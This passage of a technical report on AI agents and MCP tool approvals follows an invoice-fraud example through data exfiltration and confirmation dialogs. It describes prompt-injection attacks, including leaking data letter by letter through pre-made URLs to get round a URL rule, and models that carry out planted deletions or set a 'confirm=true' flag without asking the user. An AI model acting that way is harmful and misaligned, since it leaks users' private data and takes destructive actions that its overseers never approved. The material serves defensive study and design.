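Before it used the public record, OpenAI had tried forbidding ChatGPT to alter URLs. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security company's researchers got around that rule by giving ChatGPT a ready-made URL for each letter and digit. ChatGPT then spelled out private data by opening these URLs one after another, without changing any of them. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that OpenAI received the finding in September 2025 and patched the flaw in mid-December.

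Requiring each URL to already be in the public record makes this attack harder but doesn't rule it out. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI acknowledges the remaining leak in *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, the technical paper that accompanies its announcement. An attacker with a sizeable blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. Each visit reveals more information as the number of usable pages grows, from about 5 bits with 36 pages (log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2) to 12 bits with 4,096.

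To steal the last four digits (4471) of the supplier's real account number, an attacker would need ten indexed pages, one for each digit, and four visits. Embrace The Red suggests caching pages or refusing to open the same URL twice in a session. The attacker would then see only one visit to the page for 4, and receive 4, 7 and 1. But the attacker could get around this by using a separate set of ten pages for each position, 40 in all.

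Anthropic had a related problem with Claude's tool for fetching web pages, which could follow links inside pages it had fetched. Simon Willison (2026) describes an attack in which a researcher used a fake login page to instruct Claude to find the user's profile by navigating letter by letter. The researcher extracted the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches, but this change also makes the tool less useful for ordinary browsing.

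An assistant can reveal private information through the web pages it chooses to open. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, planted a link that led research assistants to a site offering a choice of references. If an assistant chose the page on immune response over the one on disease outcomes, for example, the site's owner learned something about the user's question. After an average of 6.5 such choices per question, their system could reconstruct the question's concepts with an F1 score of 0.89. Four existing defences, including spotlighting, changed the score by less than 0.03.

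None of those four was a public-URL check like OpenAI's. But an attacker could get past such a check by having a few plain addresses indexed in advance and later changing the text behind them, because every request would still match the record. Liang and colleagues' defence fetches a fixed number of pages regardless of the user's private information, then makes the choice locally. It cut the score to 0.39, a large improvement, but the attacker can still learn something.

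OpenAI claims one guarantee for its link check, "preventing the agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. Given the leak through choices among indexed pages, even that is best read as a strong reduction. The company also lists four things the check does not guarantee:

- that the content of a page is trustworthy
- that a site won't try to manipulate the user
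- that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions
- that browsing is safe in every other sense

The check also has to run wherever ChatGPT loads a link. Embrace The Red notes that the earlier `url_safe` check was once missing from the macOS and iOS apps, and warns that some OpenAI developers may not know they need to add the new one.

The security company PromptArmor explains on its *Threat Intelligence* page that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram may also fetch a link automatically to show a preview. If an assistant posts a URL containing private data, the preview can leak the data before anyone clicks. Willison describes a similar problem with Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Displaying images in those emails could then send data to an attacker.

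### Restricting what widgets can contact

A widget contains code written by the server's developer, so ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, an isolated frame inside the chat. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Security & Privacy*, the widget can't read the clipboard or open the browser's own dialog boxes. A content security policy, a list of permitted addresses that the browser enforces, limits where the widget can send requests. By default, the widget can contact only its declared MCP endpoints. OpenAI reviews requests for wider access and logs the traffic.

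For the invoicing widget, the policy might contain these entries:

```json
{
  "connectDomains": ["https://mcp.invoices.example"],
  "resourceDomains": ["https://images.invoices.example"],
  "frameDomains": ["https://editor.invoices.example"]
}
```

The widget can exchange data with the server and load images from the second address. If a planted script tried to send the invoices to `attacker.example`, the browser would block the request.

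The third entry lets the widget embed a whole page from another address, such as an invoice editor, which is why OpenAI turns embedding off by default and asks developers to justify it. The embedded page follows its own security policy, and the widget's other two lists don't restrict the page's requests, so the editor could contact `attacker.example` even though the widget can't.

### Data sent to a connected server

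None of these checks stops the assistant from sending private data to the invoicing server as an ordinary argument, as in OpenAI's flight-booking example. Arguments travel in the body of the message, so the address is the same as for any other call, and the bookkeeper has chosen to connect to it.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether planted text could make an assistant disclose a secret through its tools. Blunt commands never worked, but instructions reworded to look like part of the task succeeded in 31.9% of trials, even though the model had been told to keep the secret. Removing that instruction raised the rate only to 38.1%, so it had given little protection. In some tests that accessed a model through its API, every trial leaked the secret. ChatGPT leaked it in none of 48 valid trials, although a true rate of up to about 6% would be consistent with that result. The tests could not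 identify which part of ChatGPT accounted for the lack of leaks.

A tool server can forward the data it receives anywhere its hosting environment allows, as the fake Postmark package did with each email. OpenAI tells organizations to treat anything they send to a custom MCP server as shared externally. This applies even if their workspace stores data in a particular region, because the server's operator decides where its own copy goes.

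## Asking the user to confirm a write action

If the payment on invoice 1042 gets past every automatic check, only the bookkeeper can still stop it. The host holds the call, shows the bookkeeper what it is about to send and waits for an answer. A host can require confirmation only for writes instead of for every call, but then it has to identify which calls are writes.

### How a host tells a write from a read

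A tool's name doesn't reliably show whether it writes data. A tool called `sync_invoices` might fetch records or overwrite them. Since March 2025, MCP has let servers attach annotations to their tools, and a blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that describe a tool's behaviour. The last column of the table below gives the values an honest developer might choose for `pay_invoice`.

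| Annotation | What it tells the host | Assumed if missing | Value for `pay_invoice` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change can destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | Debatable |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether the host can safely repeat the same call | No | No, if a second call pays again |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes | Yes |

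A host that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as a write tool that may destroy data and reach outsiders. But many servers don't provide annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Whether `pay_invoice` is destructive is debatable. A payment only adds a transaction to the ledger, so a developer could honestly mark the tool as non-destructive, even though the firm may never get the money back. A host that asks the user to confirm only destructive calls would then send the payment without asking.

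All four annotations are hints, and nothing forces a server to set them accurately. During the original design discussion, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The Model Context Protocol specification adopted a compromise in which clients "MUST" consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, but each client decides how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for one of the protocol's development kits, is stricter, with an instruction that clients never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

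The effect of the rule about untrusted servers then depends on which servers count as trusted. The blog post reports that most clients treat every installed server as trusted. In those clients, the rule hardly ever applies.

### What a false read-only label gains

ChatGPT's developer mode treats any tool without `readOnlyHint` as a write, so leaving the label out leads to extra confirmation prompts. OpenAI says ChatGPT respects the hint when a server supplies one, which means a false label can remove those prompts. If a server's operator marks `pay_invoice` as read-only, ChatGPT could send the call without asking the user to confirm it.

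Falsely labelling a tool as read-only mainly helps a malicious operator get things they don't already have. For example, the model might put a customer's details from another server into the tool's arguments, and nobody would be asked to check them first. The label helps less where the operator already has access. They control the code behind `list_invoices`, so if the firm has given their service access to its bank account, they can move money without waiting for a call to `pay_invoice`.

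A false read-only label does more damage on an honest server than on a malicious one. A developer may mislabel a tool carelessly, or to avoid false alarms from ChatGPT's safety checks. If the honest invoicing company mislabels `pay_invoice` as read-only, the bookkeeper never gets a confirmation prompt, so whoever planted the note has to fool only the model.

A more cautious host would accept any annotation that adds a confirmation prompt, but ignore any that removes one unless an administrator has checked the tool. Users would then see more prompts for tools that are in fact read-only. The blog post recommends treating annotations from untrusted servers as information for the user and relying on firmer controls, such as network restrictions, for guarantees.

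Annotations on individual tools also can't describe the danger of using several tools together. The post uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A host could watch for this combination during a conversation. For instance, once `list_invoices` has returned text written by suppliers, the host could require approval for any call that sends information outside the firm. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

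### The approval flow in ChatGPT

In developer mode, the bookkeeper's payment would go through these steps:

1. The model writes the call to `pay_invoice`. ChatGPT classes it as a write and holds it.
2. ChatGPT asks the bookkeeper to confirm. The bookkeeper can expand the call to read the full JSON that the server will receive.
3. The bookkeeper approves or denies the call, and can also have ChatGPT remember the choice for that tool.
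4. If the bookkeeper approves, ChatGPT sends the call. The server's full reply then becomes available in the same expandable panel.

The JSON includes the account number ending in 9032, but the bookkeeper may have to open the panel to see it, and can notice the mismatch only if they know that the supplier's real account ends in 4471.

A remembered choice lasts until the user starts a new conversation or refreshes the page. Until then, it covers every call to the tool, whatever the arguments. If the bookkeeper approves a correct payment for invoice 1041 and ticks the box, the payment for invoice 1042 can go to the wrong account without a prompt.

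OpenAI advises users to have an approval remembered only if they know the application and trust it to make further writes. As when connecting a server, this precaution guards against dishonest operators but not against planted text.

A standing approval can be much narrower. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that it should cover only calls whose arguments match those the user approved, except for any the user has explicitly left open within a limit. It should also expire after a set time and number of uses. The bookkeeper could then allow up to three payments of at most £2,000 each to the account ending in 4471 before Friday, and ChatGPT would still have to ask about 9032. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, already has something close to this. Its "allow always" option applies to a command with particular arguments in a particular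 folder.

### The Responses API also asks about reads

OpenAI's Responses API, which developers can use to build their own assistants, has a different default. It requests approval before sharing any data with a remote MCP server, so calls to `list_invoices` need approval as well as calls to `pay_invoice`. This makes sense because reads can leak data too. A search for "overdue invoices from Hartley, disputed" tells the server's operator that the firm may be disputing Hartley's invoices.

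Before the model calls a tool, the API returns an `mcp_approval_request` item with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's program replies with an `mcp_approval_response` that refers to that request. According to OpenAI, each approval covers one call. OpenAI recommends reviewing everything the server will receive and suggests logging it.

The API sends the confirmation request to the developer's program, which may or may not show it to a person. The API accepts the approval even if the program approves every request automatically.

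Developers can also turn the requests off with the `require_approval` setting, either for tools they list or, with the value `"never"`, for a whole server. OpenAI's quickstart example uses `"never"` because it searches public documentation and sends nothing sensitive. If a developer copied the example to build an invoicing assistant and changed only the server's address, the assistant would make payments without asking the user to confirm them.

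### When the server asks the question

A server can also send the user its own question through elicitation, an MCP feature described in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026). The server responds to a tool call with a request for more input and a message for the user. The host displays the message, the user accepts, declines or closes it, and the host repeats the original call with the answer attached.

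Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the user fills in a few simple fields inside the host, and the host must let them review and change their answers before sending. Servers must not use a form to ask for passwords or payment credentials. For those, they must use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page outside the host. The host must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening the page, and must not load it in advance. Accepting in URL mode means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must still check whether they completed the task there.

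An honest invoicing server could use elicitation to catch the fraud on invoice 1042. It has the firm's payment history, which the host may not have, so it can compare the invoice's account number directly with the one paid last time. If they differ, it could show the user the message "This account differs from the one you paid last time. Pay anyway?" This check is better suited to detecting the change than any other described so far.

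The same question does not protect the user if the server's operator is dishonest. The operator writes the message, receives the answer and decides what to do next. The host has already sent the original call by the time the question appears, so the server can take the money even if the bookkeeper declines. The server can also make a different payment from the one described in the question.

MCP doesn't require a user's approval to be tied to a particular action, as Kodathala and colleagues confirmed by testing its development kit for Python. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced exactly the same question, and both went through once the user accepted. The kit also passed the server's message to the host unchanged, including invisible characters.

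The specification requires hosts to make clear which server is requesting information. If the user notices the label, a server can't pass off its own question as the host's. But a user's acceptance of a server's request for input (an "elicitation") can't replace the host's own confirmation. To protect the user from the server, the host itself has to ask for confirmation before it sends the tool call.

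### How OpenAI's rule changed in 2026

When developer mode arrived in September 2025, every write needed its own confirmation. OpenAI's stated rule became less strict during 2026:

| Date | OpenAI's rule for writes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Always confirm, although administrators can choose looser settings | Whitepaper |
| October 2026 | Confirm depending on permissions, context and impact, and block some risky actions | Help page |
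| Undated | Confirm by default | Developer guide |

It is hard to tell how much ChatGPT's behaviour changed between June and October. OpenAI already let administrators choose looser settings in June, so the October wording may partly describe the same system more accurately.

The difference still matters to the bookkeeper, who could take the lack of a prompt under the June wording to mean that ChatGPT had written nothing. Under the October wording, ChatGPT may also skip the prompt because it judged a write to be minor, and the bookkeeper can't see how it reached that judgement. A system that judges each action by its context can also misjudge it, as the classifiers that screen outgoing calls do.

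Blocking a call outright doesn't rely on the user to refuse, so it would stop a bookkeeper who is stealing from the firm as well as one who isn't paying attention. But when a call is blocked by mistake, an honest user can't approve it, and OpenAI doesn't list the actions it blocks. If payments to new accounts were among them, the firm could never pay a new supplier through ChatGPT.

### What administrators can set

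Enterprise administrators separately control which actions ChatGPT can take and when it must ask first. For each app, they can enable all read actions, all write actions or individual ones. They also choose whether actions added to the app later are enabled by default, disabled by default, or enabled only if they are reads. The reads-only option depends on someone classifying each new action correctly. If ChatGPT relied on the server's own label, a write mislabelled as a read would be enabled by default.

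The whitepaper lists four confirmation settings. OpenAI doesn't give examples for individual tools, so the two right-hand columns are an interpretation.

| Setting | `list_invoices` | `pay_invoice` |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm all reads and writes | Asks | Asks |
| Confirm writes only | Runs | Asks |
| Ask only before important or potentially sensitive actions | Probably runs | Probably asks |
| Allow broader use, subject to OpenAI's safety and abuse protections | Runs | May run without asking |

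Only the first setting gives the bookkeeper a chance to stop private data from leaving in a read call. It would also be tiresome, since paying five invoices might take a dozen prompts. The second is a reasonable choice for an accounts department if the tools are labelled correctly. An administrator who picks the fourth relies almost entirely on the automatic checks.

These settings apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents are assistants that members of an organization build for their colleagues. An agent's builder can decide which actions are available and when the person using it has to approve them. The bookkeeper might therefore be asked to confirm a payment in an ordinary conversation but not when making the same payment through a colleague's agent.

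### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in replacing fixed prompts with automatic judgement, by making auto mode and its classifier the default in Claude Code and announcing the same change for most Claude apps. Both companies have moved from asking about a whole category of actions to asking when software flags a particular action as risky. For the bookkeeper, the main difference is that ChatGPT still has a setting that makes it ask about every write.

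Google's published designs are for developers, so they don't show when the Gemini app asks its own users to confirm an action. Google's Agent Development Kit lets a developer pause an agent for approval. Kodathala and colleagues sent the kit five confirmations that didn't match the pending call, and it rejected all of them. Someone with write access to the kit's session database could still change the call after approval.

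For purchases, Google has a separate design, the Agent Payments Protocol, based on *mandates*, which are signed records of what the user allows an agent to pay for. A mandate can fix the payee, the currency and a budget, and the protocol rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to use a mandate for a different payee or currency. This suits the bookkeeper's problem better than a general prompt to confirm a write, because a mandate for the account ending in 4471 can't authorize a payment to the one ending in 9032.

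The protocol has two weaknesses that the developer using it has to fix. It enforces a budget across several payments only if the developer's application keeps a running total. Otherwise, two payments that are each within the budget can exceed it together. The sample approval card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the signature covers the payee's identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the person approving.

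### Models that ask on their own initiative

The host's software generates the confirmations above. A model can also learn to ask the user before it acts, which is useful where no clear tool call shows when to ask, such as on a shopping website.

In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company measured how often an early version of its browsing agent did this. The agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that called for confirmation, about as often as the two versions of Operator, its predecessor. OpenAI considers the figure too low, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. For critical actions, the results were close to perfect:

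| Critical action | How often the agent asked first |
|---|---|
| Editing permissions, such as access to a document | 100.0% |
| Sending high-stakes communications | 99.9% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |

These numbers are from July 2025, and OpenAI's models have changed greatly since. The card doesn't give the number of trials, so we can't tell how rare a failure would have to be for the test to miss it. OpenAI also ran the test to measure mistakes, so an agent that has just read a planted note claiming that the user already approved the payment may behave differently.

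OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. It refused them in 89.0% of cases, compared with 98% for the newer version of Operator. OpenAI was therefore already blocking some actions in 2025 without offering them for approval, although this depended on the model's training.

Models can also answer questions that were meant for the user. *Invisible Consent* tested six models, all now old, on mock websites with cookie notices. When given no instructions about privacy, the models accepted the cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they explicitly responded to the notice. Accepting cookies is minor compared with approving a payment, but the result is a reason to prevent the model from pressing the confirmation button itself.

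A host can require confirmation for write actions with a very short rule. In the test system described in *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026), the software blocks every call that changes something unless it has separate approval, and a request from the model never counts as approval. No model in the study tried to make such a call, so the rule is untested, but it is simple enough to check by reading it.

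### Binding the approval to the call that runs

Even if the bookkeeper reads the confirmation prompt carefully, approving it is useful only if the payment that goes out matches the one on the screen. The two can differ if the prompt describes the tool call wrongly or the call changes after approval.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) examines a problem with confirmation dialogs in programming assistants. The agent writes the summary that the user approves, so if planted text has taken control of the agent, the summary can describe something harmless while a different action runs.

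The second problem has turned up repeatedly in real products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories for three deployed agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed.

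Payment law dealt with a similar problem years ago. Under European rules for online payments, the code a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee, and the customer must be able to see both. If either changes, the code stops working. Kodathala and colleagues want the same for every important action an agent takes, and built a gateway that works roughly like this:

1. The gateway receives the proposed call and converts it to a standard form that includes every argument, every recipient and an expiry time.
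2. It computes a hash of that form, the same kind of fingerprint that a host can use to pin a tool definition.
3. It builds the approval card from the standard form. The agent's own explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
4. The user approves on their phone, which signs the hash.
5. The gateway runs the stored call once. If the agent comes back with different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

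For `pay_invoice`, the hash covers the invoice number, the amount and the account. An approval for the account ending in 4471 doesn't work for one ending in 9032, because changing a single digit changes the hash.

Kodathala and colleagues tested a card built from the call, using 15 language models as approvers. In one scenario, an agent was asked to email a report to the user's boss and added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they had only the agent's description and refused it when they had the card. Across the full set of attacks, the card raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

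The study had no human participants, so the results show what the card lets users notice, not how many would notice it. Using a second device had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy card on the same computer. Assistant makers can therefore get most of the benefit by having the host draw the confirmation dialog itself from the exact tool call.

Many development kits don't yet meet this standard. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test whether eight approval mechanisms kept the approved call fixed until it ran. Three did, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK. Google's kit did so partly, and in the other four the call could change between approval and execution. They were also able to test seven mechanisms for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could make in one run. None had one, so a compromised agent could keep asking until somebody said yes. They didn't test finished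 products such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, and a careful developer can add the missing checks.

Keeping the arguments fixed may not be enough, because the same call can have different effects at different times. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent". Suppose `pay_invoice` took only an invoice number and looked up the supplier's account itself. The bookkeeper could approve a payment for invoice 1042, and the money would go to whichever account was on file when the server ran the call. The paper's remedy, EffectGuard, tries risky actions in a dry run and ties the approval to the effect. This works only if a remote payment server offers a dry run, and a dishonest server could fake one. A tool that takes the account number as an argument is safer, because the number appears in the call.

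The host can also attach conditions to an approval. In an example from UT Austin teaching slides, the approval to publish a makeup quiz lists the students, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions. It is valid only if the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. Similarly, an approval to pay invoice 1042 could be valid only if the invoice is still unpaid, which would prevent the model from paying it twice.

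Even an accurate, tightly bound approval covers only one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that are acceptable individually but add up to something the user has ruled out. Suppose the firm's director wants to personally approve payments of more than £5,000 a week to one supplier. Three payments of £1,850 in the same week would total £5,550, but none of the three prompts would show the limit. The paper's Cumulative Consent Ledger tracks earlier actions and shows the user what the pending action would complete. The paper's four principles for a prompt are to restate what the user wanted, bind the review to the exact action, state the combined consequence, and make only claims the user can check.

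### A poor dialog and a better one

A host could meet the recommendation to ask before a sensitive operation with a dialog like this one:

```text
Invoicing wants to use pay_invoice

"Paying the supplier invoice that is due this
week, as you requested."

[ ] Remember for this conversation

[ Deny ]   [ Approve ]
```

The model wrote the sentence in quotation marks after accepting the note on the invoice as true. The dialog doesn't show the amount or the account. A bookkeeper who compared the dialog with the original request would find that they match. Ticking the box would also approve every later payment in the conversation.

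A better dialog draws its facts from the call and from the host's own records:

```text
Pay £1,850.00 to an account you have not paid before?

You asked:         "Pay whatever is due this week"
Invoice:           1042
Amount:            £1,850.00
Account:           ending 9032   NEW
Last paid account: ending 4471
Account came from: free-text note on the invoice
Total this week:   £5,550.00 with this payment
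Server:            mcp.invoices.example

Written by the assistant, not checked:
"The supplier has changed banks."

[ Don't pay ]   [ Pay £1,850.00 to account ending 9032 ]
```

The invoice number, amount and account come directly from the tool call's arguments, and if the bookkeeper approves, the host runs the call with exactly those arguments. The last paid account and the weekly total come from a record of earlier approved payments. They can't come from the model, which planted text could influence, or from the server's latest reply, which a dishonest operator would control. There is no box for remembering the choice, because approving one new account is no reason to approve the next.

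Any host can show the arguments, but marking an account as new is much harder. The host has to identify `account` as the field for the payee and work out which supplier the payment is for, and the server's schema may not make either clear. An administrator could supply that information for the few tools that move money. The line about the free-text note is harder still to produce, because the host has to track where each value came from, as CaMeL does with its tags.

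Kodathala and colleagues add that the card itself should make hidden characters visible, list every recipient in the title and flag any recipient the user hasn't dealt with before. They also say it should separate labels that the agent or server chose from the host's own, so that an argument named "Verified" doesn't look like a verdict from ChatGPT. The better dialog omits the supplier's name for a similar reason. If the name came from the invoice, the fraudster could have typed it, and it would make the new account look familiar.

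## How often deployed software asks before a destructive call

A confirmation dialog protects the bookkeeper only if the host shows it. MCP recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls, but either the host or the server can ask for confirmation. The specification leaves open whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host can't relay its question. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of hosts and servers to measure how often either one asks.

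One example is a database server in the official MCP registry. Before its tool deletes a whole database, the server sends the user a question through elicitation. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the tool deletes the database without asking. By default, the programming assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat don't relay such questions or prompt before MCP calls, so their users could lose the database without being asked.

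Most of the hosts in the study don't ask the user before a destructive tool call. Yet a server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its developers, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

### What servers do before a destructive call

Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if it can send messages, make payments, run any command it is given, or permanently erase or overwrite data. That definition covers `pay_invoice`, however its developer labels it. They sorted destructive tools into five tiers by the server's default behaviour.

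| Tier | What the server does before `pay_invoice` runs | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and it doesn't label the tool destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive, but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise pays | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

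A T2 server might require the argument `confirm=true`, or return a preview with a token for the model to send back. The model can supply either one without involving the user. When the check is impossible, T3 tools proceed (fail open) and T4 tools refuse (fail closed).

The estimates come from 1,000 code repositories of registered servers, including the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. A rule-based program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two language models from different companies independently labeled a sample of 366 flagged tools, and a third model resolved their disagreements. This process classified 269 of the 366 tools as destructive.

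The models' tier labels were largely accurate when Yao and colleagues checked them. Two people classified 60 of the tools without seeing the labels, and the tier they agreed on matched the models' label for 58. The researchers also edited the code of 20 tools to put each in a known tier, left four tools unchanged and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models classified all 54 cases correctly. The models were less reliable at deciding which tools are destructive. Of the 56 tools that the two people were sure about, the models had labelled five as destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as one that renames a project.

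The main result is that an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (tiers T0 and T1 combined), with a 95% interval from 82% to 95%. This estimate depends heavily on a much smaller sample of 40 repositories, in which the researchers listed every tool and found that their program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. They added those missed tools to the estimate. Leaving out any one of the repositories with missed tools keeps the total between 87% and 91%. The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, and T0 alone could be from 43% to 88%.

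A registry also contains many servers that nobody uses. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to launch 400 randomly chosen servers that run on the user's own machine. Only 195 worked. Another 53 needed credentials, and most of the rest never started. Yao and colleagues read code without running it, so some of their destructive tools probably belong to servers that don't work. But popular servers didn't look safer. In the 200 most-starred repositories, 43% of the flagged destructive tools were T0, compared with 34% in the rest.

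Very few servers ask the user anything. In 19 of the 1,000 repositories, 168 tools ask for confirmation by default before a destructive action. When the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools accept confirmation from the model instead, 30 proceed without confirmation and 38 refuse to proceed.

*Approvals and safety*, from the software-delivery company Harness, describes a server whose write tools request confirmation through elicitation and stop if they can't get an answer. Harness lists Claude Desktop as not yet supporting elicitation, so people who use the server there probably can't make changes with it.

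### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts, favouring the most popular in each category. Twenty-five are applications and 16 are development kits for building assistants. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation of each application, or in the simplest documented use of each kit. A second agent, from another company, traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

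| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | Development kits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 7 | 0 | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed |
| Decides from the server's annotations | 1 | 0 | Codex CLI |
| Lets a classifier decide | 1 | 0 | Qwen Code |
| Has no approval step | 16 | 16 | Cline, Goose, LibreChat, n8n, LangChain's MCP adapters |

By default, 32 of the 41 hosts have no approval step. Only six of those 32 show the user a server's own question by default, so a T3 tool runs without approval on the other 26. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference to an ordinary call in 39 of the 41 hosts, because the host either prompted anyway or ignored the label.

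Development kits that don't prompt by default are partly designed that way, since the developer decides what the finished assistant does. Twelve of the 16 kits offer an approval option or a way to add a check before each call. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, has an approval option, but it is off by default for local MCP servers, so a developer who never finds the setting will ship an assistant that calls those servers' tools without asking.

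Two other studies seem to report better results for hosts, mostly because they count different things. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 client applications on GitHub and found a blocking approval step in 37.2%. Switches for enabling or disabling servers or tools in advance appeared in 77.2%, and 20.0% had neither control.

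Majeed and colleagues recorded whether the code contains an approval step, but a new user may not see that step. They describe the desktop assistant 5ire as asking before each tool call, while Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The two studies may also have read different versions. In the newer study, 8 of the 25 applications (32%) ask through rule-based prompts that are on by default. That is close to 37.2%, but the populations differ too much for the gap to be meaningful.

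Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 40 programming assistants in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. Users had to turn on automatic approval in 26 of the 30 that clearly offered it, and some form of MCP permission was active by default in 22 of 29. These safer-sounding figures don't necessarily contradict the finding that 32 of 41 hosts had no approval step, because an assistant can ask before it runs a shell command and still send an MCP call without asking. This probably explains why Zhu and colleagues rate automatic approval as off by default in Cline, OpenCode and Kilo Code, where Yao and colleagues found no default prompt for ordinary MCP calls. "MCP permission" is also a broad category that includes limits on which servers and tools are available.

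Zhu and colleagues also tested automatic approval under attack. In six assistants running the same model, turning it on raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6% and the share of legitimate task checks that passed from 77.1% to 95.4%. With automatic approval off, however, another language model answered the permission requests in place of a person, so the experiment shows the value of having some reviewer but not how well people would review the requests.

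### A planted deletion and a flag the model sets itself

Yao and colleagues checked their reading of the code by running seven hosts against a harmless test server that stores notes. When they asked each host to delete one note, the programming assistant OpenCode and four development kits deleted it without asking for confirmation. Crush and Codex CLI, used interactively, showed a dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the deletion.

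The user then asked the assistant to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". They had planted an instruction in the returned list to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The instruction took four forms, including a fake error message and a note claiming that the account's owner had already confirmed the deletion.

The researchers tried this with five low-cost models in the four development kits. One version of the server only labelled the tool destructive. Another required `confirm=true`, and they tested it both with planted text that named this flag and with text that didn't. The table gives the number of planted deletions that went through in 80 runs per condition.

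| Model | Label only | Flag required, not named in the planted text | Flag required and named | Total of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five models together carried out the planted deletion in 479 of their 960 runs (50%). Including DeepSeek's model, the rate is 40%. The models varied so much that neither average predicts much about a particular assistant, and stronger models would probably resist more often. The choice of development kit mattered much less. Each kit accounted for 240 of the 960 runs and between 105 and 126 of the deletions.

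The flag provided little protection. When the planted text didn't mention it, the models still set it and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts, because the tool's schema and the server's refusal message both named it. Even DeepSeek's model, which ignored every planted instruction, sent `confirm=true` on its first call for the deletion the user had requested in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation and without asking the user. If an invoicing server had a `confirm` argument on `pay_invoice`, the model that had just read the fraudster's note would decide whether to set it.

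### Pairing each tool with each application

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen under the default settings. For the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs enforce no human approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9% of pairs and the server does so in only 2.9%, so the host's default decides most outcomes. Across all 41 hosts, 74.9% of pairs enforce no human approval.

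Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the unapproved share for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%. The seven add almost nothing to the unapproved total, since counting each of them as zero would give 47.4% across all 32 applications. However, the researchers coded these seven from documentation rather than source code. ChatGPT is not among them, but including it would lower the share slightly further if it asks before writes by default, as OpenAI's developer guide describes.

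These percentages count every application equally, regardless of how many users it has, and the 41-host figure does the same for hosts, so they don't show how often real calls go unapproved. People also change the defaults, as when a company turns on approval in a development kit or someone tired of prompts turns them off. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists commands for skipping approvals during one session and warns about a setting that removes the prompts in every workspace. The study also counts a prompt as approval whether or not anybody reads it.

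### Three ways to close the gap

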